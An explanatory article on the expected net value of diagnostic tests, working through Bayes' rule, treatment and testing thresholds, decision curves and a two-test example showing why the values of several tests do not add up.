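# The expected net value of diagnostic tests, and why the values of several tests do not add up

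## Diagnostic tests as decisions about information

A diagnostic test is a procedure for finding out about a condition that nobody can see directly, such as a disease in a patient or a failed part inside an engine. Most tests are sometimes wrong, and every test has a cost, which may include money, skilled people's time, delay, and pain or injury. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, uses the expected net value of information (ENVI) to measure whether a test is worth its cost. ENVI is the expected improvement in a later decision from knowing the test result, minus the expected cost of testing.

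The expected net value of information (ENVI) is simple to calculate for a single test. But the ENVI of two tests together generally differs from the sum of their separate ENVIs, because what one test can add depends on what the other has already shown. A physician choosing among ten tests therefore cannot evaluate each test separately and order every one that has a positive ENVI.

### States, actions and payoffs

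Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out what a person needs before analysing such a choice: the actions under consideration, the states the world might be in, the experiments available and their possible outcomes, a number for how good each combination would be, and probabilities. A small invented case can carry all of this. A physician has a patient who is either ill or well, and can either treat the patient or not. The payoffs are:

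| | Patient is ill | Patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | +100 | −100 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 |

We can assign zero to leaving an ill person untreated, however harmful the illness is, because only the difference between the two actions within the same state affects the choice. If the values for an ill patient were −500 without treatment and −400 with it, the gain from treating would still be 100 and nothing below would change.

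Two tests, A and B, are available, and each costs 2. Their errors are independent given the disease, which means that once we know whether the patient is ill, the result of A does not help predict the result of B.

The cost of a test has to be on the same scale as the payoffs so that it can be subtracted from them. Here a cost of 2 is as bad as losing a 2 percent chance of treating an ill person who needs it. Raiffa and Schlaifer argued that a common scale exists more often than one might think, even when no money is involved. In their example, the director of a clinic testing a new drug may measure the benefit of the final choice in patients cured, and the cost of the trial by its effect on the number of participants cured. The director can put side effects on the same scale by asking how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be to make them worth accepting.

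### How a result changes a probability

The prior probability, p, is the probability of disease before the test. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result if the disease is present, and specificity is the probability of a negative result if it is absent. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for clinicians, gives the exercise electrocardiogram as a real example. About 70 percent of people with coronary artery disease have a positive result, as do about 15 percent of people without it, so the sensitivity is about 0.70 and the specificity is about 0.85. Tests A and B each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8.

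The probability that a patient with a positive result is ill depends on the prior as well as on these two numbers. Among 1,000 patients with p = 0.30, 300 are ill, and 240 of them test positive. Of the 700 who are well, 140 also test positive. So 240 of the 380 patients with positive results are ill, and the probability of illness after a positive result is 240/380, or about 0.63. The other 620 patients test negative, and 60 of them are ill, so a negative result lowers the probability to 60/620, or about 0.10.

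The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. For a positive result:

P(ill | positive) = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

For a negative result, 1 − sensitivity replaces sensitivity, and specificity replaces 1 − specificity. The calculation is quicker in odds. A positive result from test A is four times as likely in an ill person as in a well one (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds of illness by four, from 3:7 to 12:7. A negative result divides the odds by four.

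The same test result can therefore imply different probabilities of disease in different patients. In the primer's example, about two-thirds of men with atypical angina (chest pain that exertion brings on less predictably than in typical angina) have coronary disease, and a positive exercise test raises the probability to about 0.90. If the probability before the test, p, is 0.30, a positive result raises it to only 0.67.

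Treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test is a simplification. According to the primer, a test may miss more cases early in a disease than late. Many tests also produce a measurement rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the level that counts as positive. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the best cut-off depends on the prior, and that models with a fixed cut-off lead to too little testing. The running example leaves out both complications.

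### The treatment threshold

If the probability of illness is p, treating has an expected payoff (the average of the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) of 100p − 100(1 − p), which is 200p − 100. Not treating has an expected payoff of 0. The two are equal at p = 0.5, which is called the treatment threshold. The physician should treat if p is above this threshold and not if it is below.

*DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, derives the threshold for any four payoffs. If B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill, compared with leaving them untreated, and L is the loss from treating someone who is well, then treating is at least as good as not treating when pB ≥ (1 − p)L. The threshold is therefore L / (B + L), which is 0.5 in the running example, where B and L are both 100.

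In practice, thresholds can be far from one half. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, many physicians would give anticoagulants to a patient with a 5 to 10 percent chance of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, if the patient were allergic to the contrast agent that the definitive test requires. If the formula describes their reasoning, they judge the benefit of treating a patient who has an embolism to be 9 to 19 times the harm of treating one who doesn't.

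The threshold also determines whether an untested patient is treated, which is central to how *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* values a test. At p = 0.30, the patient in the running example goes untreated because treatment would have an expected payoff of −40. A positive result from test A raises the probability to 0.63, above the threshold, so the physician treats. A negative result lowers it to 0.10, and the decision doesn't change.

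### Why a test has no value apart from a decision

The gross value of a test, G, is the expected payoff when the physician chooses the best action after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff when the physician has to choose now. ENVI is G minus the expected cost of testing, including any harm and delay. These are expected values because the physician has to decide whether to test before seeing the result. A false positive may lead to the treatment of a well person, who would have been better off without the test. ENVI averages over such cases and the favorable ones, weighted by their probabilities.

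An accurate test can still be worth nothing. *DECIDE-Lab* states the proposition that a test's gross value is positive only if at least one possible result would change the action. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of a patient with typical angina, who has a 0.90 probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 0.98, and a normal one lowers it to 0.76. Most physicians would begin medical treatment at well below 0.76, so they would treat this patient whatever the test showed. For that decision, the test's gross value is zero and its ENVI is minus its cost.

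A firm diagnosis can also be worth little because it doesn't lead to anything useful. *Using value of information to guide evaluation of decision supports* compares two versions of a case in which a 64-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. In one, doctors can treat the cause effectively, so finding it quickly is worth a great deal. In the other, the cause is barely treatable, so testing is useful mainly for ruling out treatable causes, and further tests to identify the actual cause add cost with little benefit.

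Patients often want to know what is wrong with them whether or not anything can be done. ENVI accounts for this only if the analyst includes relief, dread, or the chance to plan one's affairs among the payoffs or actions. Otherwise, the analysis counts them as zero.

### Where the idea and its names come from

Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the general theory for statistical sampling. They defined the expected value of perfect information as the value of learning the true state for certain, and the expected value of sample information as the expected value of learning the result of a real, fallible experiment. Subtracting the experiment's expected cost from the latter gives what they called the expected net gain of sampling, which is the same quantity as ENVI. They also distinguished evaluating an experiment as a whole from evaluating it step by step, which means judging whether a second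 part is worth doing given the result of the first. Their book covered only experiments that are more convenient to evaluate as a whole, so it left out much of what makes diagnosis hard.

Claude Shannon's theory of communication measured information by probabilities alone, so news of two equally likely events carries the same amount of information even if one would ruin the recipient financially and the other would hardly matter. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, wanted a measure that took account of consequences. In *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984), he asked what a decision maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity. No real investigation of that quantity could be worth more than this amount.

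Howard published an example in 1966 in which the values of information do not add up. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost of doing the work (anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally likely) or its rivals' lowest bid (anywhere from 0 to 2, all values equally likely). Learning its own cost would raise its expected profit by 1/96. Learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, since this lets the company control whether it wins the contract. Learning both would raise it by 29/96, which is more than the sum of the separate gains, 28/96, even though the two quantities are independent.

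*Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) brought this kind of reasoning to medicine with a program that weighed the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost and value of further tests. In a commentary on the paper, Borst (1999) considered the question of what tests are worth still largely unsolved. Borst wanted physicians to ask, before requesting any test, whether a positive result would change the treatment, what would follow from a negative one, and how far the result might mislead them.

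The name ENVI appears in Kalagnanam and Henrion (1988), *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, a conference paper that compared mechanics' rules for finding engine faults with a calculated order of tests. By then many researchers had turned away from decision theory, partly because the numbers were hard to get, and Kalagnanam and Henrion conceded that ENVI can give its users "a voracious appetite for numbers". Users need the cost and accuracy of every test, the prior probability of every disease, and the payoff of every treatment in combination with every disease. Kalagnanam and Henrion also stated in passing, without proof or example, that the ENVIs of several tests "are not additive", so one must typically compute the ENVI of each testing strategy separately, and that with many tests the number of strategies is vast.

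Other writers use other names, and the names do not all stand for the same quantity. Some include the cost of the test and some do not:

| Name | Used by | Is the cost of testing already taken off? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of sample information (EVSI) | Raiffa and Schlaifer | No |
| Expected net gain of sampling | Raiffa and Schlaifer | Yes |
| Value of diagnostic information | *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* | No |
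| Expected value of diagnostic information | *DECIDE-Lab* | Yes, including the wait for the result |
| Expected net value of information (ENVI) | Kalagnanam and Henrion | Yes |

Health economists also use incremental net benefit, the difference between two strategies in benefit minus cost. The incremental net benefit of testing over acting without testing equals ENVI if both measures count the same benefits and costs.

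### The value of research into a test

In health economics, "value of information" often means the value of finding out how good a test is. For example, *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests*, which concerns tests for acute kidney injury, estimates the expected value of perfect information at £11.62 per patient, or about £66 million over ten years for the whole population of patients. These figures are upper limits on the value of removing the uncertainty about whether the health service should use the NephroCheck test at all, for instance by running trials. They do not measure the benefit of giving a patient the test.

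One of the two values can be high when the other is low. A test known to be excellent has a high ENVI for the right patient, but further research into it is worth almost nothing. Both values depend on whether the new information could change a decision. The kidney study found that better figures for patients' quality of life were worth £0, as expected when no plausible new figure would change the decision. In the running example, the accuracy of tests A and B is known and only the patient's condition is uncertain.

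### Which tests, in what order, and when to stop

Even with only two tests, the physician has eight options for the patient at p = 0.30. She can decide without testing, run A alone, run B alone, or order both together. She can also run either test first and order the other only if the result is positive, or only if it is negative. Waiting for the first result saves money when the second test turns out to be unnecessary, but in an emergency the delay may be worse than the expense of the second test.

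Raiffa and Schlaifer thought it hopeless to look for the best of all possible courses of action. They expected people to pick out a few reasonable candidates by intuition and to calculate only where it seemed likely to be worthwhile. For a physician or a mechanic, each candidate is a complete plan that specifies which test to do first, what to do after each result, and when to stop testing and act.

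## Calculating the net value of a single test

When only one test is available, the physician can decide now or run the test and decide afterwards. Comparing these two options takes five steps, which calculations for longer plans repeat at each stage.

### The calculation

For the patient at p = 0.30 and test A:

1. Find the best action without the test. At this prior it is not to treat, for a payoff of 0.
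2. Find the best action after each result. A positive result raises the probability of illness to 0.63, where treating is worth about 26. A negative result lowers it to 0.10, where treating would be worth about −81, so the physician does not treat and the payoff is 0.
3. Average over the results. A positive result has a probability of 0.38, and 0.38 × 26.3 + 0.62 × 0 = 10.
4. Subtract the payoff from step 1. The gross value, G, is 10 − 0 = 10.
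5. Deduct the cost of the test. ENVI is 10 − 2 = 8.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, the 240 true positives gain 100 each from treatment and the 140 false positives lose 100 each. The total gain is 24,000 − 14,000 = 10,000, or 10 per patient.

Now suppose p = 0.15. Of 1,000 patients, 120 are ill and test positive, and 170 are well and test positive. The probability of illness after a positive result is 120/290, or 0.41, still below the treatment threshold of 0.5. The physician would not treat the patient after either result, so G is 0 and ENVI is −2.

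The general formulas use B and L, the benefit of treating an ill person and the loss from treating a well one. If an untested patient would go untreated, then

G = p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × L

because the test adds treatment for true positives and, mistakenly, for false positives. If an untested patient would be treated, then

G = (1 − p) × specificity × L − p × (1 − sensitivity) × B

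because the test spares the true negatives a useless treatment and deprives the false negatives of a useful one. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives both expressions, on the assumption that the physician always follows the result. At p = 0.15 the first expression comes to −5, which is what treating every patient with a positive result would yield. A physician who may disregard a result would do so here, so whenever the expression is negative, G is 0.

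| Prior, p | After a positive result | After a negative result | Gross value, G | ENVI | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0 | −2 | 15 |
| 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 1 | −1 | 21 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 30 | 28 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0 | −2 | 15 |

### The lower and upper limits of gross value

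Gross value is never negative. To see why, imagine that the physician runs the test and throws the result away. She then acts as she would have acted without it, and her expected payoff is the same. If instead she picks the best action after each result, she does at least as well after every one of them, and so at least as well on average. In symbols, with r for a result and a for an action:

Σ P(r) × max over a of E[payoff of a | r] ≥ max over a of Σ P(r) × E[payoff of a | r]

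The right-hand side is the expected payoff of the best action without the test.

If one action is best after every result, the two sides are equal and G is zero. If two possible results call for different actions, and each action is strictly better than the other after its own result, the left-hand side is larger and G is positive. *DECIDE-Lab* proves the same thing geometrically, using a plot of the best action's payoff against the probability of illness. In the running example, the plot is flat at 0 up to a probability of 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 100. The probabilities after testing always average back to the prior (0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30). At p = 0.30, a straight line between the points at 0.10 and 0.63 has a height of 10, while the plot is at 0, and G is the difference. G is zero when both points lie on the same straight stretch of the plot, because the same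 action is then best after either result.

*Establishing the Value of Diagnostic and Prognostic Tests in Health Technology Assessment* (Soares, Walker and colleagues, 2018) works through a hypothetical case in which 60% of patients are ill. It measures payoffs in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. Treatment gives an ill patient an extra 0.8 QALY and reduces a healthy patient's total by 0.6. Treating everyone without testing yields 1.64 QALYs per patient. Testing everyone and treating them all whatever the result yields 1.63, and the difference of 0.01 is the burden of the test itself. Testing everyone and treating only those with positive results yields 1.666. This is 0.026 QALY more than treating everyone without testing, so the test's net value is 0.026 QALY per patient.

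The value of a test also has an upper limit, because no result can help the physician do better than treat every patient who is ill and no patient who is well. At p = 0.30, a physician who always did this would average 0.3 × 100 = 30. This is the value of perfect information, the most that Howard's clairvoyant could charge. In general, the limit is pB for a patient who would otherwise go untreated and (1 − p)L for one who would otherwise be treated. In the case that Soares and colleagues constructed, the limit is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 QALY, about nine times the net value of their imperfect test.

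This limit doesn't depend on the test, so if a test costs more than 30, the physician can rule it out for the patient at p = 0.30 without knowing its accuracy. *Interpreting relative utility for probabilistic predictions* (2026) uses the same limit to scale relative utility, which is the gain over the better of treating everyone and treating no one, as a share of the gain from perfect prediction. Test A's relative utility at p = 0.30 is 10/30, or one third. Its 60 missed cases and 140 false alarms per 1,000 patients account for the other two thirds.

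### The range of priors in which testing pays

With B and L both at 100, the general formula for test A reduces to G = 100p − 20 below the treatment threshold and G = 80 − 100p above it. Setting each equal to the cost of 2 gives the two priors at which the physician is indifferent about testing:

100p − 20 = 2, so p = 0.22

80 − 100p = 2, so p = 0.78

Below 0.22 the physician should neither test nor treat. Above 0.78 she should treat without testing. Between the two she should test and follow the result. For any test with cost c, the same algebra gives a lower limit of

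[(1 − specificity) × L + c] / [(1 − specificity) × L + sensitivity × B]

and an upper limit of

[specificity × L − c] / [specificity × L + (1 − sensitivity) × B].

Pauker and Kassirer introduced these limits to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), calling them the "testing" threshold and the "test-treatment" threshold. In their scheme, a physician uses a single number, the probability of disease, to choose whether to withhold treatment, test, or treat at once.

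ENVI is highest at the treatment threshold, where the physician is least sure what to do. Test A's ENVI is 28 at that point. A higher cost narrows the range of priors over which the test is worth doing. The range runs from 0.30 to 0.70 at a cost of 10, and shrinks to the single point 0.5 at a cost of 30. Even at test A's actual cost, the range is slightly narrower than the set of priors at which the result could change the action, which runs from 0.20 to 0.80. At p = 0.21, a positive result would just justify treatment, but the test's gross value of 1 is less than its cost.

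These limits are too narrow if the physician can move the test's cut-off. Suppose a lower cut-off gives test A a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Testing with that cut-off is worthwhile up to p = 0.91, so a physician who can choose either cut-off should test from 0.22 to 0.91. The bias towards too little testing that Mungan identified can make the lower limit too high, the upper limit too low, or both.

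### Peirce's formula and net benefit

The formula for patients who would otherwise go untreated is much older than decision theory and came out of an argument about tornado forecasts. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Service published the results of an experimental forecasting programme, reporting that over 95 percent of the forecasts were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh 2024) analyses one of Finley's data sets, which has 934 forecasts. Of the 25 that predicted a tornado, 11 came true, and three other tornadoes occurred that Finley had not forecast. He was right 917 times, or 98.2 percent of the time, but a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 920 times, or 98.5 percent.

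The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied within months, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, with two measures. The first is the proportion of tornadoes forecast minus the proportion of tornado-free occasions on which Finley forecast one. It comes to 0.77 for these data, and Beh points out that medical statisticians now call it Youden's index, sensitivity + specificity − 1. The second measure, the average profit per prediction, is the first formula for G, with B as the profit from a correct tornado forecast and L as the loss from a false one. For the same data, it gives (11B − 14L)/934, so the forecasts were worth acting on only if the profit from a correct one was more than 14/11, or about 1.3, times the loss from a false one. Peirce did not treat the case in which people would take precautions unless the forecast was for no tornado, which needs the second formula.

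Vickers and Elkin took up Peirce's second measure in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They divided it by B, so that an analyst needs only the ratio of L to B and not their sizes. That ratio equals the odds at the treatment threshold, which gives

net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × threshold odds.

Net benefit is measured in true positives. For test A at p = 0.30, the threshold odds are 1 and net benefit is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, would interpret this as equivalent to finding and treating ten ill patients in every hundred, with no false positives. Multiplying the net benefit by B gives back the gross value of 10.

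Net benefit equals G/B only when the alternative is to treat nobody. At p = 0.60, test A has a net benefit of 0.40, but treating everyone without testing already has a net benefit of 0.20, so the test's gross value is 20, not 40. This is why a decision curve, which plots net benefit against the treatment threshold, also includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) reports that decision curves are now the primary method for assessing whether a prediction model is clinically useful. It also cautions that net benefits at different thresholds cannot be compared or added without further assumptions. Dividing by B hides any difference in B between thresholds.

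*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a formula in which both the prior and the treatment threshold can vary. A decision curve varies only the threshold, and Pauker and Kassirer varied only the prior. The formula implies that a test that costs nothing has value only if the treatment threshold lies between the probability of disease after a negative result and the probability after a positive one. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical test for high-grade prostate cancer, with a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, in men of whom 10 percent have the disease. A negative result lowers the probability of cancer to 7 percent, and a positive one raises it to 31 percent. The test is therefore useful to a man whose threshold for a biopsy is a 10 percent risk, but not to one whose threshold is 5 percent.

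### Why the more accurate test may be worth less

A second test has a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.70 and the same cost as test A. It is more accurate by Youden's index (0.65 compared with 0.60), but at p = 0.30 its gross value is 28.5 − 21 = 7.5, which is lower than test A's 10.

Sensitivity matters only for patients who are ill, and specificity only for those who are well. *DECIDE-Lab* shows that, wherever the physician acts on the result, an extra percentage point of sensitivity adds 1 percent of pB to gross value, and an extra point of specificity adds 1 percent of (1 − p)L. At p = 0.30, these are 0.3 and 0.7. The rival test has 15 more points of sensitivity, which add 4.5, and 10 fewer points of specificity, which subtract 7, so its gross value is 2.5 lower. The two tests are equally good at p = 0.40, and the rival is better at higher probabilities of disease.

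*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) shows the same conflict in real data. The study used six variables, such as age and blood pressure, to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years among 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study. It turned the predictions into a yes-or-no test at the cut-off with the highest Youden index, a predicted risk of about 31 percent. The test did well for a physician whose treatment threshold was near 31 percent, but as the threshold moved away from that figure, its net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or no one.

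A test that is better on both sensitivity and specificity can't have a lower gross value, because the physician who uses it makes fewer mistakes of each kind. It can still have a lower ENVI because of its cost or burden. A test with 0.95 for both sensitivity and specificity would have a gross value of 25 at p = 0.30. If it cost 20, its ENVI would be 5, which is lower than test A's. In the example from Soares and colleagues, a definitive test identifies every patient correctly and so has the full gross value of 0.24 QALY, but its burden reduces this by 0.20, to 0.04 QALY.

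### What counts as a cost

The cost of a test is everything the physician gives up by running it, whatever the result. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* calculates it as the money spent on the test plus the harm the test does to the patient. The cost excludes the price of later treatment because the payoffs already include it, which makes B smaller and L larger. Counting it again would understate the test's net value.

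*The Health Technology Assessment Approach of the Economic Value of Diagnostic Tests* (Bardey, De Donder and Zaporozhets, 2024) describes a common way to combine money and health, called net monetary benefit, which multiplies the health gained by a fixed sum per QALY and subtracts the money spent. Dividing the money spent by that sum instead gives an answer in health. Suppose that the 100 points for treating an ill patient stand for one QALY, and that a health service values a QALY at £20,000. If a test costs £300 and does harm worth 0.005 QALY, the two together subtract 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02 QALY, or 2 points, from its value. Economists disagree about how to set the sum per QALY. Some base it on what people would pay for better health, and others on the health that the same money would have produced elsewhere in the system. Soares and colleagues allow for the second view, in which spending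 the £300 displaces other patients' care and so reduces their health.

An analyst who has no QALY figures can ask physicians instead. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking them how many patients they would test to find one true case if the test were perfect. The analyst then divides one by the answer to get the "test harm" and subtracts it from net benefit. An answer of 50 gives a test harm of 0.02, which is again 2 points in the running example.

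Delay is harder to express as a fixed sum because the loss depends on who is waiting. If waiting for the result of test A lowers the benefit of treating an ill patient from 100 to 90, the loss falls only on the ill patients who are eventually treated. At p = 0.30 they make up 24 percent of those tested, so the delay lowers the average benefit by 2.4 points and ENVI falls from 8 to 5.6. At p = 0.60 the average loss is 4.8 points. *DECIDE-Lab* accounts for delay by multiplying later payoffs by a factor below one. The same factor can account for the chance that a patient never comes back for the result.

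All of these methods subtract the cost of the test from the expected payoff. This works when payoffs are linear in money, so that each pound is worth the same however many the payer has left. Otherwise, the calculation has to subtract the cost from the payer's wealth in each outcome before valuing and averaging the outcomes. Take a farmer with £400,000 who is deciding whether to treat a crop for blight, with the payoffs of the running example in thousands of pounds. If she values every pound equally, she should pay up to £10,000 for test A at p = 0.30. Suppose instead that she values money by its logarithm, so that losing a tenth of her wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. Before the fee, a false positive would leave her with £300,000 and a true positive with £500,000, so she would mind the fee more after a false positive. She would also mind losing £100,000 more than she would welcome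 gaining it. When the fee is subtracted in each outcome, she should pay at most about £5,300.

Subtracting a test's cost from its expected value gives a nearly exact net value for a health service that spreads small costs over many patients, but a less reliable one for a patient who pays for an expensive scan out of savings.

### How wrong inputs change the answer

None of the numbers in the formula is known exactly. A first check is to move one input at a time until ENVI falls to zero. For test A and the patient at p = 0.30:

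| Input | Value used | ENVI is positive if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.30 | between 0.22 and 0.78 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | above 0.53 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | above 0.69 |
| Benefit of treating an ill person | 100 | between 67 and 900 |
| Loss from treating a well person | 100 | between 14 and 157 |
| Cost of the test | 2 | below 10 |

The decision to test looks safe by this standard, and specificity is the main concern. But small errors in two inputs can together make ENVI negative. If the prior is 0.25 and the specificity 0.75, both well inside their ranges, ENVI is −0.75.

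Overestimating a prior that is below the treatment threshold makes a test look more valuable than it is, by one point of ENVI for each percentage point of error in the running example. Above the threshold, overestimating the prior makes the test look less valuable. An error does no harm if it leaves the patient on the same side of both testing limits, because the physician still makes the right choice. An error that crosses a limit can substantially reduce the payoff. A physician who thinks that p is 0.30 when it is 0.15 will run test A and treat every patient with a positive result, for an average payoff of −7, whereas doing nothing would give 0. If she thinks that p is 0.85 when it is 0.60, she will treat at once and forgo a test with an ENVI of 18.

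Errors of this size are common, at least on questionnaires. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 American primary care practitioners, who read short descriptions of patients. Their median estimate of the probability of pneumonia in one patient was 80 percent, while the evidence supported 25 to 42 percent. For breast cancer in a woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, their median estimate was 5 percent, while the evidence supported 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Almost all would have given antibiotics for pneumonia after a positive chest X-ray, and 72.5 percent would have done so after a negative one. For that majority, the X-ray had no gross value as a guide to antibiotics. Practitioners may do better with real patients than they do on a questionnaire.

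Physicians appear to test some patients unnecessarily and miss others who need testing. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) compared physicians' decisions to test for heart attack with the risk that an algorithm predicted, and used later outcomes to check whether the physicians or the algorithm had been right. Physicians tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who did not benefit, but failed to test others whose risk was predictably high. Telling physicians to test less across the board would therefore reduce unnecessary testing but leave more high-risk patients untested.

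People can agree on every probability and still disagree about L, the harm of an unnecessary treatment. Raising L can either raise or lower ENVI. At p = 0.30, raising L from 25 to 43 increases test A's gross value from 8 to about 18, because identifying the patients who don't need treatment becomes more useful. Raising L further lowers the value, because the physician would leave an untested patient untreated and a false positive does more harm. *DECIDE-Lab* recommends reporting the range of payoffs over which a strategy stays best. Using test A stays best for any L from 14 to 157, so two people whose estimates of the harm differ tenfold might still agree to run it.

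Accuracy figures from other populations can overstate a test's sensitivity or specificity in the physician's own patients. This never makes the test look worse than it is, and makes it look better whenever the physician would act on the result. If test A's specificity is 0.70 in these patients rather than the published 0.80, its ENVI at p = 0.30 is 1 instead of 8. If its specificity is 0.60, a physician who still treated everyone with a positive result would do worse than one who never tested.

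A test's accuracy can also differ between patients at the same clinic. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, tend to overstate it in people with darker skin, so a Black patient needs follow-up care more than a white patient with the same reading. *Clinician Behavior When Skin-Tone Affects Test Results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.5 million emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals and found that Black patients received less follow-up care than white patients with the same reading. Using a single sensitivity for the whole population would overstate the oximeter's value to Black patients and hide their need for a different cut-off.

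## Calculating the value of two tests together

The values of tests A and B do not add up. Kalagnanam and Henrion gave no example of this. Valuing a pair of tests takes the same five steps as valuing a single test, except that the average is over four combinations of results instead of two results.

### The interaction between tests A and B

Suppose 1,000 patients with p = 0.30 all have both tests. The tests' errors are independent given disease status, so the probability that both tests are positive is the product of their separate probabilities. This is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for an ill patient and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a well patient.

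| Results | Ill patients | Well patients | Probability of illness | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 192 | 28 | 0.87 | Treat |
| Only A positive | 48 | 112 | 0.30 | Do not treat |
| Only B positive | 48 | 112 | 0.30 | Do not treat |
| Both negative | 12 | 448 | 0.03 | Do not treat |

One positive and one negative result cancel out, because a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by four and a negative result divides them by four. The physician therefore treats only the 220 patients with two positive results. The total gain is 19,200 − 2,800 = 16,400, so the pair has a gross value of 16.4 per patient. Each test alone has a gross value of 10, so adding the two values gives 20, which overstates the value of the pair by 3.6.

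The interaction between two tests is the amount by which the value of the pair differs from this sum:

interaction = G(A and B) − G(A) − G(B)

Tests with a negative interaction are substitutes, and tests with a positive one are complements. This definition does not include the costs of the tests. If the physician orders both tests at once, she pays 2 + 2 = 4, so the ENVI of the pair (12.4) is still 3.6 less than the sum of the two ENVIs (16). Running the tests one after the other can cost less.

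A and B are substitutes at p = 0.30, but not at every prior:

| Prior, p | G(A) | G(B) | Sum | G(A and B) | Interaction | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 | +6.2 | 15 |
| 3/11 (about 0.27) | 7.3 | 7.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 0 | 27.3 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 16.4 | −3.6 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | −30 | 50 |

A physician who valued the tests one at a time would order too few at one end of the table and too many at the other. At p = 0.15 she would reject both, although together they are worth 6.2 and cost 4. At p = 0.50 she would order both and waste the cost of one. The separate values at that prior add up to 60, but no set of tests can be worth more than Howard's clairvoyant, who would be worth 50.

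For priors between 0.2 and 0.5, a short formula gives the interaction. In this range one positive result from a single test justifies treatment, so G(A) and G(B) are both 100p − 20. With both tests, the physician treats only after two positive results:

G(A and B) = 100 × 0.64p − 100 × 0.04(1 − p) = 68p − 4

interaction = (68p − 4) − 2(100p − 20) = 36 − 132p

This is zero at p = 36/132 = 3/11. Below p = 0.2, neither test has any value alone, and the interaction is 68p − 4. It reaches zero at p = 1/17 (about 0.06), below which even two positive results do not justify treatment. The interaction rises from 0 at p = 0.06 to a peak of 9.6 at p = 0.20, then falls to −30 at p = 0.50. The values above 0.5 mirror those below it. A and B are therefore complements when p is between about 0.06 and 0.27 or between about 0.73 and 0.94, and substitutes when p is between about 0.27 and 0.73.

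### The value of the second test after the first

Although the separate values don't add up, the value of A and the *conditional* value of B do. The conditional value of B is what B is worth once the result of A is in hand. Averaging it over the possible results of A gives

G(A and B) = G(A) + Σ P(r) × G(B after result r)

where r is a result of A. At p = 0.30, A is positive with a probability of 0.38 and raises the probability of illness to 0.63. For a patient with that probability, B is worth 80 − 63.2 = 16.8. A negative result from A lowers the probability to 0.10, where B is worth nothing. The expected conditional value of B is 0.38 × 16.8 = 6.4, and 10 + 6.4 = 16.4.

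For any two tests, the expected payoff with both results minus the expected payoff with neither equals the gain from adding A to nothing plus the gain from adding B to A. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, express the second gain as the average improvement over the action the physician would have taken with A alone. Here, B changes the action only for the 160 patients in every 1,000 who test positive on A and negative on B. With A alone, the physician would have treated them all. Leaving them untreated spares 112 well patients unnecessary treatment but denies 48 ill patients treatment they need, so the average net gain per patient is 64 × 100 / 1,000 = 6.4.

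At p = 0.15, B leads to treatment instead of preventing it. A positive result from A raises the probability to only 0.41, and a positive result from B then raises it to 0.74. B is worth 21.4 to the 29 percent of patients who test positive on A, which averages to 6.2 over all patients. At p = 0.50, A moves the probability to 0.80 or 0.20, and a contrary result from B can only bring it back to 0.50, where both actions are equally good. B is therefore worth nothing after A, even though it is worth 30 alone.

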